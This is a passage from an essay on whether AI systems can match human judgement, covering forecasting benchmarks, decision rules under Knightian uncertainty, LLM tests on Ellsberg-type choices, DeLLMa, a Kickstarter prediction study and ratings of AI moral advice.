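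Failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none, and the uncertainty is large. The institute cautioned that many of the 95% confidence intervals overlapped substantially, and that the results fitted parity better than an AI lead. In *The Copier Line*, a reanalysis of the public data by Dominus (2026), Cassi's system beat the market's Brier score on market questions by 0.022 (interval 0.006 to 0.040). The superforecasters beat it by 0.017 (interval 0.002 to 0.035), but only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had been settled.

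### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied within days in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the institute was comparing improving AI systems with people who had made their forecasts once, in 2024. The institute had acknowledged that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. It plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early October.

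Good Judgment also complained that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. This is partly wrong, because Karger and colleagues describe a group stage, about halfway through the nine-day exercise, in which the superforecasters could see and discuss one another's forecasts. But only about eight superforecasters on average answered each question, whereas Good Judgment says it normally assigns at least 16 and lets them update their forecasts as news arrives. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post made the opposite complaint, that the benchmark compared a single LLM with the median of a crowd, which usually beats the crowd's individual members. That complaint has less force now that the leading entries also combine several forecasts.

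A second objection is that access to data helps on many questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, points out that dataset questions have long records and clear base rates, and that developers now know exactly which sources the questions use. Some market questions are similar, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The institute agrees that LLMs may have an advantage on dataset questions, so it considers market questions the better test of human-like forecasting skill.

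But the official has no reason to care whether a good flood estimate came from insight or from reading every gauge record in the county. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, argues that people often use judgement in place of analysis that would take them too long. Preseen's agent, for example, could read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. If he is right, some of what people call judgement is a shortcut that a fast enough machine does not need, though speed would not help where there are no records to read.

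The objection that AI forecasters copy market prices is more damaging, and the evidence for it came from the institute itself. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's answers to market questions correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Cassi's system also uses market prices openly. If its forecast differs much from the market's, an LLM reviews the forecast and may change it. This step improved the system's score by nearly 0.01.

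To measure how much the entries added to the market price, Dominus tested 527 of them against the price on the day forecasts were due. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. The comparison was demanding because the price in the prompts was ten days older and less accurate, so an entry that copied it would also have tended to lose. Before the correction, only the superforecasters and Cassi's system clearly beat the market. Copying the old price would not explain Cassi's result, but outside teams do not publish their prompts, and a system could also look up newer prices for itself.

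The superforecasters also had the market prices, and some used them. One wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right. So the comparison between people and machines is fairer than the objection about copying prices suggests, but neither score shows how well the forecaster would do without a market, and the official has no prediction market for her stretch of river. In the institute's test runs, LLMs without prices did barely better on market questions than someone who always says 50%. Those LLMs also had no access to news, so their results are a poor guide to how a full forecasting system would do.

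Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market while superforecasters beat it. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters put its probability at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s. Being right at 100% instead of 92% improves a Brier score by only 0.006, and being wrong would have worsened it by a full point. One such success is weak evidence of better judgement, although Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

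### Contests on the same questions

Metaculus has compared people and bots without relying on old human forecasts. Between January and April 2026, ten of its Pro forecasters, chosen from the best on the platform, answered 99 questions that the bots also answered. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots. It picked the bot team by its results on other questions and combined each team's forecasts. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the bot team scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025, it had scored −20.03.

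The Pros were more accurate on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. Nine of the ten Pros also finished above every individual bot, though Metaculus warns that luck affects individual rankings more than team scores. The results suggest that the two teams were nearly equal and that the best single bots were still slightly behind the best people.

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, the Hindustan Times reported. AI systems also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Hundreds of entrants forecast the answers to questions such as the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan who built the winning bot, estimated that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had together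 raised more than $15 million. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the contest covered only four months.

With so many entrants, a contest's winner is likely to be lucky as well as good. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who made this point about ForecastBench in a survey: "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." Dominus calculated that about two entries would appear to beat the market even if none could, and two appeared to. He considers it fair to take both seriously because other people had singled them out before he ran his tests. That reasoning works for the superforecasters but less well for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out because it already led the leaderboard.

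Trading profits are also weak evidence of skill, because the best returns among all traders will include some lucky ones. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in its history. Luck is a less likely explanation for AI systems taking three of the top five places in the Metaculus Cup. Together with the spring contest, that result makes it likely that the best AI systems now roughly match strong human forecasters on questions settled within a few months. Nobody has yet shown that they beat a full team of superforecasters who discuss and update their forecasts.

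### What the questions leave out

ForecastBench includes some forecasts ten years ahead, but nobody can score the first of those until 2034. Researchers could instead test LLMs on past events, but the LLMs' training data may include the outcomes. Telling an LLM to ignore those outcomes does not work well. Metaculus cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores between LLMs given this instruction and LLMs whose training data did not include the outcomes. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks that people are still better than AI at forecasting years ahead, but there has not been enough time to test this properly. Some events may be impossible for anyone to predict. Weather forecasts become no better than chance about 15 days ahead, because small differences in the atmosphere grow so quickly.

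Base rates can also mislead when the underlying process is changing. Astral Codex Ten reports that human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. Some experts think these errors are related and may not continue. Others suspect that starting from the past and adjusting slightly is the wrong way to forecast AI progress.

Decisions also depend on conditional forecasts, which give the chance of one event if another happens. In 2024, Karger and colleagues asked LLMs for the chance that two events would both happen, or that one would happen without the other, from which conditional probabilities can be calculated. The best LLM scored 0.130, against an estimated 0.076 for superforecasters (lower is better). The human estimate combined forecasts of single events as if the events were independent, which probably made people look worse than they were. According to Astral Codex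 Ten, the institute tested conditional questions again about a year before the post and found that AI systems still did significantly worse on them. Experts there believed that AI remained behind top superforecasters on such questions, and they were preparing a new benchmark.

Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show the official what her choice would cause. Suppose that 20 similar homes have faced a flood warning, 10 on dangerous nights and 10 on mild ones. Moving the residents always causes one death. Staying causes 5 deaths on a dangerous night and an average of 0.2 on a mild one. Managers moved the residents on 9 of the dangerous nights and 1 of the mild ones. The homes that moved their residents had 1 death each, and the others had an average of (5 + 9 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.68. An accurate forecast would predict more deaths for a home that moves its residents than for one that doesn't,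 even though moving them saves 4 lives on a dangerous night. Moving looks worse because managers mostly did it on dangerous nights, while most of the homes that stayed faced mild ones.

A causal forecast has to compare moving and staying at the same level of danger. To do this, an AI system could make a separate conditional forecast for each combination of relevant facts. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team but manageable for a machine. The method still fails if it omits a fact that affects both the decision and the deaths. It is also hard to check, because nobody can see what would have happened if the official had chosen differently. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on many times. Success would show that a system can separate causes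 from correlations in the game, but a real flood involves causes that no game designer has listed.

In all these tests, someone else has already decided what to ask and what will count as a yes. That removes both the vagueness of a phrase like "serious risk" and the work of noticing what matters. Good Judgment reports that when it asked LLMs to write forecasting questions on complex topics, the questions relied on data that did not exist, had ambiguous criteria and missed the political context. The company has a commercial interest in that finding and gives few details of the trials, but it is right that the benchmarks do not measure this skill. An AI system could estimate the chance of a flood accurately and still not help the official if the danger is a power failure at the receiving hospital and nobody has asked about it.

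## Choosing when no probabilities can be given

The official has to choose tonight, with estimates from 5% to 30% and no good reason to prefer one. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished this position from ordinary risk. An insurer can price fire insurance because fires among thousands of similar houses happen at a steady rate. An entrepreneur with a new product has no comparable set of cases, so nobody will insure her against failure. Knight argued that profit is the reward for bearing this kind of uncertainty.

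### Savage's small worlds and Ellsberg's urns

The statistician Leonard Savage offered a way to remove Knight's distinction. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he listed conditions that consistent choices should meet, and proved that anyone who meets them acts as if she had given every state of the world a probability and every outcome a utility (a number for how much she values it), and picked the option with the highest expected utility. These probabilities are her degrees of belief, and the bets she would accept reveal them. If the official would pay up to 20p for a ticket that pays £1 if there is a flood, she treats the chance of a flood as 20%, even if no record supports that figure. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory as reducing uncertainty to risk.

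Savage did not think anyone could follow the theory in full, because they would have to list every state of the world and every plan they might follow. He considered this beyond human power even for planning a picnic. He therefore applied the theory to "small worlds", simplified models in which the decision-maker lists the states and outcomes beforehand. He admitted that he had no usable test for whether a small world leaves out something important. For example, a table with one column for "flood" and one for "no flood" is a small world that omits whether the road washes out.

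In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg challenged the theory even for small worlds. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) reproduces a version with two urns. One holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, and the other holds 50 of each. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on within either urn, but many would rather bet on the second urn, whichever colour they are betting on. No probabilities fit these preferences. Preferring the second urn for both colours implies that red and black each have less than a 50% chance in the first urn, but the two chances must add up to 100%.

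Ellsberg's other example uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets is the first pair with yellow added to both. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, a result that pays the same whichever bet is chosen should not affect the choice, so adding yellow should not reverse people's preference.

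Economists call this preference for known chances "ambiguity aversion", and they disagree about whether it is a mistake. Howard Raiffa argued that it is, because a person can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on. If the unknown urn holds 70 red balls, she wins with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5, and the result is the same for any other mix. Tossing a coin between moving and staying would not help the official in this way, since expected deaths could still be anywhere from 0.75 to 2. *On rereading Savage* (2021) adds that people who make separate bets on independent draws may not be violating the sure-thing principle.

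Human behaviour doesn't settle the dispute. Dembo and colleagues found that people's choices fitted expected utility as well under uncertainty as under risk, although there was more for rival theories to explain under uncertainty and individuals varied widely. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, ran an experiment very close to Ellsberg's and got similar choices, but none of the classical models of ambiguity aversion could explain the choices in their version. A machine that copied people would therefore not follow any agreed theory of good choice.

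### Whether unstable worlds favour people

The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, think Savage's theory misleads people outside small worlds. In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), they argue that an invented probability hides what the decision-maker doesn't know. They recommend asking "What is going on here?", building a story that explains the situation, inviting others to challenge it, and choosing a plan that would survive surprises. The official might keep buses at the door and move the frailest residents first, so she can still change the plan at midnight.

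The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues in *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (2022) that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data, whereas human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty. He calls this the "stable-world principle". One of his examples is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu-related visits to doctors from people's searches. It missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak, which began out of season, and in later years it greatly overestimated flu. Gigerenzer and his colleagues found that they could get better estimates by simply assuming that the current rate would equal the latest rate doctors had reported.

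That method is also an algorithm that a spreadsheet can run. The example is good evidence that simple methods beat complex ones when conditions change, but it doesn't show that people beat machines. Gigerenzer could reply that a person had to recognise that the situation was unstable and choose the simple method, but that is a narrower claim. Anyone making the general claim that people beat machines in unstable situations also has to explain why AI systems now roughly match strong human forecasters on wars and elections, which are also unstable, even if someone else has written the questions.

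Kay and King object to false precision, which is a fault in people as well as machines. Their objection would be an argument against computers in general only if no computer could act without a probability for every outcome.

### Rules that need no probabilities

A computer can choose without settling on a probability, because several formal rules need only the range of estimates. Moving the residents leads to 1 expected death whatever the chance of a flood. Staying leads to 0.5 expected deaths at the lowest estimate of that chance and 3 at the highest.

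The worst-case rule picks the option whose worst result is least bad. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler built a theory of choice around it called maxmin expected utility. *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (2026) lists this theory among the models that respond to Ellsberg. The best-case rule picks the option with the best possible result.

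Minimax regret compares options by their regret, which is the gap between an option's result and the best result available. If the 5% estimate is right, staying is best, so moving has a regret of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the 30% estimate is right, moving is best, so staying has a regret of 3 − 1 = 2. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smaller.

Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. If the worst case gets a weight of *w*, staying scores 3*w* + 0.5(1 − *w*) = 0.5 + 2.5*w*. Staying and moving score the same when *w* is 0.2.

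| Rule | Score for moving | Score for staying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1 | 3 | Move |
| Best case | 1 | 0.5 | Stay |
| Minimax regret | 0.5 | 2 | Move |
| Weighted | 1 | 0.5 + 2.5*w* | Move if *w* is above 0.2 |

In this example, a weight of 0.2 has the same effect as a 20% belief in the highest estimate and an 80% belief in the lowest, because both average to the break-even point of 10%. But the weight expresses caution, and in other choices caution and belief have different effects. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, and any number of them might be red. A person who gives the worst case a weight of 0.6 values a £1 bet on red at 40p, because the worst case is that no balls are red and the best is that all are. She values a bet on black at 40p for the same reason. The two values add up to only 80p although one of the bets is certain to win £1, which is the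 pattern Ellsberg described.

Each rule has odd consequences. Under the worst-case rule, the official evacuates everyone whenever a single estimate is above 10%, so one alarmist forecaster can trigger an evacuation, and the rule doesn't specify whose estimates to include. If she ignored the estimates and applied the rule to the flood itself, she would compare 10 deaths with 1 and evacuate even if the chance of a flood were one in a million. Repeated evacuations can also lead to more deaths than staying. If the true chance of a flood were 5% at each of 20 warnings, evacuating everyone every time would lead to 10 more deaths on average.

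Minimax regret can change its ranking of two options when a third is added. Suppose the highest estimate were 18%, so that staying would lead to at most 1.8 expected deaths. The largest regrets would be 0.5 for moving and 0.8 for staying, so the official would move everyone. A colleague then suggests taking the residents upstairs, which protects them in a shallow flood but traps them in a deep one. Suppose this would result in 0.1 expected deaths if the low estimate is right and 2 if the high one is. The largest regrets become 0.9 for moving, 0.8 for staying and 1 for going upstairs. The official should now let everyone stay, even though the only change is an added option that she rejects.

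A programmer could write any of these rules in a few lines, so a machine can choose even when the probabilities are unknown. But the rules disagree, and none of them contains a reason to prefer it to the others. The official might favour caution because the residents depend on her and death is irreversible. If she wrote that reason down as a rule for choosing rules, she would have to justify the new rule too. People and machines both face this regress, and people stop it with reasons they find good enough. A developer who builds one rule into a system has made that judgement for the user.

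The rules also need a list of options and outcomes, so they can handle a flood whose probability is unknown but not a failure nobody has imagined.

### How language models treat unknown chances

An LLM has no fixed rule of this kind unless someone supplies one, so researchers have tested how LLMs answer Ellsberg-type questions. In *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, Chen, Kirshner and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a set of 18 tests for human biases. *AI Thinks Like Us*, a summary by the publisher, INFORMS, lists ambiguity aversion among the biases that ChatGPT showed. It also reports that ChatGPT did not neglect base rates or keep spending to justify money already spent.

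Newer but smaller models show the preference even more clearly. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a choice between a 50/50 gamble and an urn with unknown chances. Most of the models chose the known gamble nearly every time, far more often than people typically do. This may exaggerate the strength of the preference, because when the two gambles pay the same, a consistent chooser with even a slight preference for known chances will pick the known gamble every time. To measure the strength, researchers would have to raise the prize on the unknown urn until the model switched. The models may also have learned the usual human answer from their training data, since Ellsberg's urns appear in many textbooks.

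The same researchers tried to make the models respond as a sad person would, because some human studies have linked sadness to greater indifference between known and unknown chances. One of their two methods increased this indifference in two small models, Qwen3-4B and a reasoning version of Olmo3-7B. A simulated mood is no reason to accept more uncertainty, so the result suggests that these models' caution is a habit that irrelevant changes can shift, as they can in people.

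An LLM might also fail to notice that a question has no determinable answer. For *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large answered 36 questions meant to involve Knightian uncertainty. All four called the answer indeterminable for only 6 questions, gave the same definite answer to 5, and were not unanimous on the other 25. The paper treats the 5 shared answers as a sign that those questions were less open than intended, and it calls for repeated runs. Because this was a screening exercise, it is better evidence of inconsistency between models than of how often each one was wrong.

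Some laboratory results look much better. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) tests five leading LLMs on tasks involving uncertainty, risk and rule changes. But researchers can call a choice near-optimal only if they know the optimum, and the official's problem is hard because nobody knows it.

### Making a model follow decision theory

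*DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) presents a procedure that makes an LLM follow Savage's approach step by step. The user gives the goal, the options and some background documents. The LLM names the unknown factors that could affect the result and a few possible values for each. For a farmer choosing a crop, the factors might be the weather and next year's demand. The LLM then rates each value on a six-step scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and a program converts these ratings into probabilities.

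The program next draws possible futures at random from these probabilities and pairs each future with each option. The LLM ranks the pairs in small batches, for example "plant pears, with drought and high demand" against "plant apples, with good rain and low demand". A statistical model turns the rankings into utility scores. Ordinary code then averages the scores for each option and picks the option with the highest average.

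Liu and colleagues tested this on two kinds of choice. In the first, the LLM was given a September 2021 US government report on fruit markets and chose the fruit that would bring in the most revenue the next year. In the second, it was given two years of monthly share prices and chose a share to hold through December 2023. DeLLMa, running on GPT-4, chose the best fruit in 73.3% of problems and the best share in 64.2%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model that answered directly, chose correctly in 33.3% and 35.0%. Random choice would have found the best fruit about 30% of the time. Direct prompting did badly because the LLMs tended to repeat the sentiment of the documents without working out what would happen if conditions changed.

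These figures rest on much less evidence than they appear to. The 120 fruit problems are all the sets of two or more that can be drawn from the same seven fruits in a single year. The year's best fruit appears in 63 of them, so a system that always picked that fruit when it was available and got every other problem wrong would still score 52.5%. The share test also covers only seven investments in one month. All the models are now old, and a current one might do much better when it answers directly.

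In a more informative check, which used fewer sampled futures, the team replaced the LLM's probabilities with equal ones. GPT-4's accuracy on fruit fell only from 60.0% to 58.3%. Gemini 1.5 also lost less than 2 points, but Claude 3 dropped from 40.8% to 32.5%. For two of the three models, then, most of the benefit came from comparing the options across several possible futures. This partly supports Kay and King's view that the story matters more than the number, although here an LLM generated the futures.

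If the official used DeLLMa for the care home, she could read the list of factors and see that the road was missing. However, she would have to watch for errors caused by the program treating the factors as independent. Suppose a flood and a road failure each have a 20% chance. The program would give a 4% chance of both happening together. If the road fails exactly when the river floods, the correct figure is 20%, so the program would underestimate the chance of both by a factor of five.

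### Thirty new ventures

A product launch is close to Knight's original example. In 2025, a team led by Felipe Csaszar at the University of Michigan tested whether LLMs could predict which launches would succeed. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) describes the test, which used 30 American technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, a website where members of the public fund new products. The projects had launched after the models' training data ended, and the researchers registered the predictions before the results were in.

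GPT-5 condensed each project's page into an anonymous summary of about 500 words that left out the money raised so far. Nineteen LLMs then predicted which project in each possible pair would raise more, with every pair shown in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons per model. Each project's number of wins determined its rank. The researchers also recruited 346 managers online, who judged three pairs each. Three investors ranked all 30 projects on paper while being filmed. They were students or recent graduates of a leading business school and had previously worked in finance or consulting.

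The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a ranking that correlated at 0.74 with the money the projects raised. The best investor's ranking correlated at 0.45, the worst investor's at 0.04, and the managers' combined ranking at 0.19. Gemini put 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with 67% for the best investor, although the paper gives that second figure as about 60% elsewhere.

With only 30 projects, chance could explain part of this. The gap between Gemini and the best investor had a p-value of 0.063, just missing the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Picking the best of 19 models after seeing the results also makes that model look better than it is. Still, the average correlation across all 19 was 0.51, higher than any person's, so the result does not depend on one lucky model. In a second round, with 26 other projects and no human participants, the models' correlations were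 somewhat lower and their ranking changed a good deal, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and versions of GPT-5 were again among the best.

The method also favored the models. Their rankings came from many separate comparisons, while the investors had to order everything at once, which Csaszar and colleagues explain gives a less stable ranking. The managers did make paired comparisons, but they were paid just $7.50, plus a small chance of a bonus. An experienced investor would also normally see photographs of the product and question its founders.

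The managers did much better on the question an investor cares about most. The researchers added up the money raised by each ranking's top five projects and compared it with the total for the five that raised the most. The managers' choices captured 85% of that total, about as much as many of the best LLMs, while the best investor's captured 50%. But two projects, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, accounted for 78% of the total. A top five without both could not score above 67%, so the score depends mostly on whether a ranking put those two projects in its top five.

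When the researchers combined the ranking from Gemini, the best model, with the best investor's, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.67. Larger groups of people and models also did worse than Gemini alone. This is to be expected when a strong judge and a much weaker one are given equal weight. The researchers did not test what would happen if an investor read the model's analysis and corrected its mistakes. An investor also could not have known beforehand which model to trust, since the Claude models ranked near the bottom of the LLMs despite high scores on other benchmarks.

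### Whether past data can supply new theories

The business scholars Felin and Holweg argue in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024) that AI cannot replace people in decisions under uncertainty. Because an LLM learns from what people have written, Felin and Holweg expect it to reproduce the prevailing view. They imagine an LLM trained on everything published by 1633. Nearly all the astronomy in its training data would place the Earth at the centre, so the LLM would reject Galileo's view. It might well also accept astrology, which the respected astronomer Tycho Brahe had defended in print.

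Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds and concluded that people would never fly. Otto Lilienthal died in a glider in 1896. Samuel Langley's machine failed in public nine weeks before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Felin and Holweg argue that anyone who matched their beliefs to the evidence would have given up.

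Wilbur Wright wrote that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". He and his brother asked what causes flight, and divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering. LeConte had looked at how much birds weigh, while the Wrights watched how birds position their wings in a turn. They then built a wind tunnel and found that some of Lilienthal's figures overestimated lift. Felin and Holweg conclude that people can use a causal theory to decide which experiments to run, and that those experiments produce new data. A system that only predicts from existing data has no basis for choosing such experiments.

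The venture study counts against part of this argument. Most of the LLMs predicted how new products would do better than the managers and investors did, even though the results did not yet exist. Past data evidently contain much information about some new cases. However, Csaszar and colleagues accept that they tested only the evaluation of ideas people had already had, such as the ring and the vacuum cleaner. The study also covers only one market, where members of the public decide within weeks and their tastes may change slowly enough for old patterns to hold. It includes no case like powered flight, where past results supported the wrong prediction.

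Felin and Holweg's examples also have weaknesses. They admit that they chose flight with hindsight, and that it is hard to tell beforehand whether a belief is ahead of its time or false. Unlike the Wright brothers, many inventors defied the evidence and were wrong, so defying the evidence is not enough to guide a decision. The physicist Lord Kelvin rejected flying machines as firmly as their imaginary LLM rejects Galileo, which suggests that the ability they describe is also rare among people.

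Felin and Holweg's account of LLMs also fits the systems of early 2024 better than later ones. They describe truth for an LLM as a matter of how often a claim appears, but developers now also reward models for correct answers to problems that can be checked, even when another answer is more common. They pointed to François Chollet's puzzles, which test whether a system can solve unfamiliar problems, as a task that exposed LLMs' reliance on memory. By July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation had verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 on the original version of the puzzles. Felin and Holweg had already set a harder standard, formulating the right problem, and they allowed that future AI might meet it.

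Predicting the winner among finished proposals doesn't test that ability. A fairer test would be to give a system a misleading record and see whether it looks for the cause. Suppose the care home has stayed dry for 60 winters, but a planning file shows that a new estate upstream now drains into the river. A system that relied on the record would report a low risk, whereas one that reasoned as the Wrights did would send someone before the rain arrived to measure how fast the new drains fill.

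## Weighing values that conflict

Measuring the new drains would improve the official's estimate of the flood risk, but it wouldn't help her decide how much residents' safety should count against their wish to stay. Suppose every forecaster agrees that the chance of a flood is 20%. A resident who stays then has a 2.5% chance of dying, and one who moves has a 1.25% chance. One woman understands these figures and still wants to stay in the room she shared with her late husband. Even with the risks agreed, the official must decide whether lowering the woman's chance of dying by 1.25 percentage points justifies moving her against her will.

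More facts would help with parts of this decision. The woman might agree to go if her neighbour went too, and the official can find that out by asking. The official could also look up how much extra danger people accept for higher pay, but she couldn't work out from that how much this woman should have to accept.

Fair Observer's *King Solomon's Secret Algorithm* (2026) uses the biblical story of two women claiming one baby to suggest that relying on data can make judgement worse. The story is a poor example of conflicting values, because Solomon's difficulty was that he didn't know which woman was the mother. Their reactions to his threat to cut the baby in half told him. The official's decision, by contrast, is still difficult once she has all the facts.

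Philosophers including Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have argued that some values are incommensurable. Suppose the woman thinks hard and finds neither staying nor moving better. If the two were exactly equal, any small improvement to one would make it better. Cutting the risk of the move from 1.25% to 1.24% should then make moving better, but it probably wouldn't. So the options aren't equal, although neither is better, and no pair of scores can represent that. John Broome explains such cases differently, as vagueness about which option is better. Others think that one option is better and people just can't tell which. This last view is the only one on which there is a hidden right answer that a more intelligent machine could find.

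### Trade-offs, votes and precedents

A developer could choose a fixed trade-off anyway. Suppose 40 of the 80 residents want to stay, and a system counts each unwanted move as *v* deaths. Moving everyone then counts as 1 + 40*v* deaths and leaving everyone counts as 2, so the system recommends moving them if *v* is below 0.025. This method is consistent, and anyone can see the number and dispute it. But the number is the same for a resident who has thought about her death for years and one who misheard the forecast. Enough small losses will also outweigh any number of deaths, so if *v* is 0.02, preventing 100 unwanted moves counts as much as saving two lives.

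Ranking the values avoids that result, but if life always comes first, the system will move all 80 residents against their will to reduce the expected deaths by one in a million. *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark, tests whether LLMs can follow an explicit ranking of moral norms even when it conflicts with their default tendencies. An LLM that did this perfectly would be easy to control, but the person who wrote the ranking would have weighed the values.

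The official may also be unsure which moral theory is right. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord propose handling this much like uncertainty about facts. She gives each theory a probability, multiplies it by how much better that theory rates one option than the other, and adds up the results. Suppose she gives 60% to a theory that counts only deaths, and 40% to one that forbids moving competent people against their will. The first theory rates moving everyone as better by one life. If the second rates staying as better by the equivalent of *r* lives, she should move everyone when 0.6 is greater than 0.4*r*, which means when *r* is below 1.5.

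Neither theory gives a value for *r*, the exchange rate between them, so the problem of incommensurable values arises again between theories. A theory that the official considers very unlikely can also determine the result. If she gives a 1% probability to a theory on which these forced moves are as bad as 1,000 deaths, that theory adds the equivalent of 10 deaths to the case against moving people, which outweighs the one life saved by moving them.

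One remedy is to give each theory votes in proportion to its probability, regardless of how much is at stake according to that theory. In a "moral parliament", an idea that Ord developed with Nick Bostrom and later with Toby Newberry, imaginary delegates for each theory bargain over the decision. The delegates for consent might agree to move residents who can't decide for themselves, in return for letting the others stay if they want to. This removes the need for *r*, but someone has to choose which theories get seats and how the delegates bargain. The method also gives no extra weight to a theory on which the stakes are enormous, even if that theory is right about them.

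A machine could instead reason from similar cases. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics. For situations such as a patient refusing treatment, an ethicist rated how strongly each possible response involved the duties to respect autonomy, avoid harm, do good and be just. She also said which response was right. The program then looked for a rule that explained all her judgments and applied it to new cases. Because it needed one definite answer per case, it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

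Even with a single teacher, someone has to decide what makes cases similar. A resident who refuses to board an evacuation bus resembles a patient who refuses surgery, except that firefighters may later have to risk their lives to rescue the resident. Past cases can't show whether that difference matters unless someone has already judged a case that depended on it.

LLMs learn from far more cases, and conflicting examples don't stop them from answering. But users can't see which examples shaped an answer, and the model's implicit trade-offs may change without notice. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that from one version to the next, ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian, meaning more favorable to sacrificing one person to save several. An official who consulted it before and after such an update might get opposite recommendations for the same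 home.

### What a rating of "more moral" measures

Researchers have no agreed answers to check moral advice against, so many have asked people what they think of it. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair, and an undergraduate had written the other. The researchers had picked the best student passages from a class of 68. The raters, who didn't know that a computer was involved, compared the passages on ten qualities. On a scale where 10 meant always choosing GPT-4 and 0 meant no overall preference, the median rater favoured GPT-4 by 3 points for intelligence, 2 for rationality and 1 for virtue. Ratings for compassion did not differ significantly.

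The researchers then told the raters that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked them to identify it. About 80% of the raters were right more than half the time, so GPT-4 failed to pass as human, possibly because its answers seemed better.

The acts included an armed robbery and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, so the test hardly required weighing values. GPT-4's passages were also longer, averaging 405 characters compared with 324 for the human passages, and 70% of raters later said the human and computer passages differed in length. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the higher ratings to style.

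Danica Dillion and colleagues used harder cases, from the New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' dilemmas. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 of these dilemmas and judged GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that people reading quickly may reject an answer that Appiah reached after long thought, and that their average opinion isn't more reliable than his. Some of the columns may also have been in GPT-4o's training data.

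In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) partly addressed both problems. They used 20 of Appiah's columns published after the release of the GPT-4 model they tested, and recruited academics and clergy as well as business students and members of the public. They also gave GPT-4 one of his replies as a guide to style. When raters had to choose without knowing who had written each reply, they found GPT-4's advice more useful 57% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out chance. These results suggest that GPT-4 could write advice that readers, including some specialists, found about as useful as a good columnist's.

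A second experiment, with 642 people, shows how much ratings depend on things other than the advice. People chose GPT-4's advice 46.8% of the time when the researchers labelled who wrote each piece of advice, and 53.7% of the time when they hid the labels. In another group, which saw only the dilemmas, people said they would rather consult an AI than a human expert 27.4% of the time.

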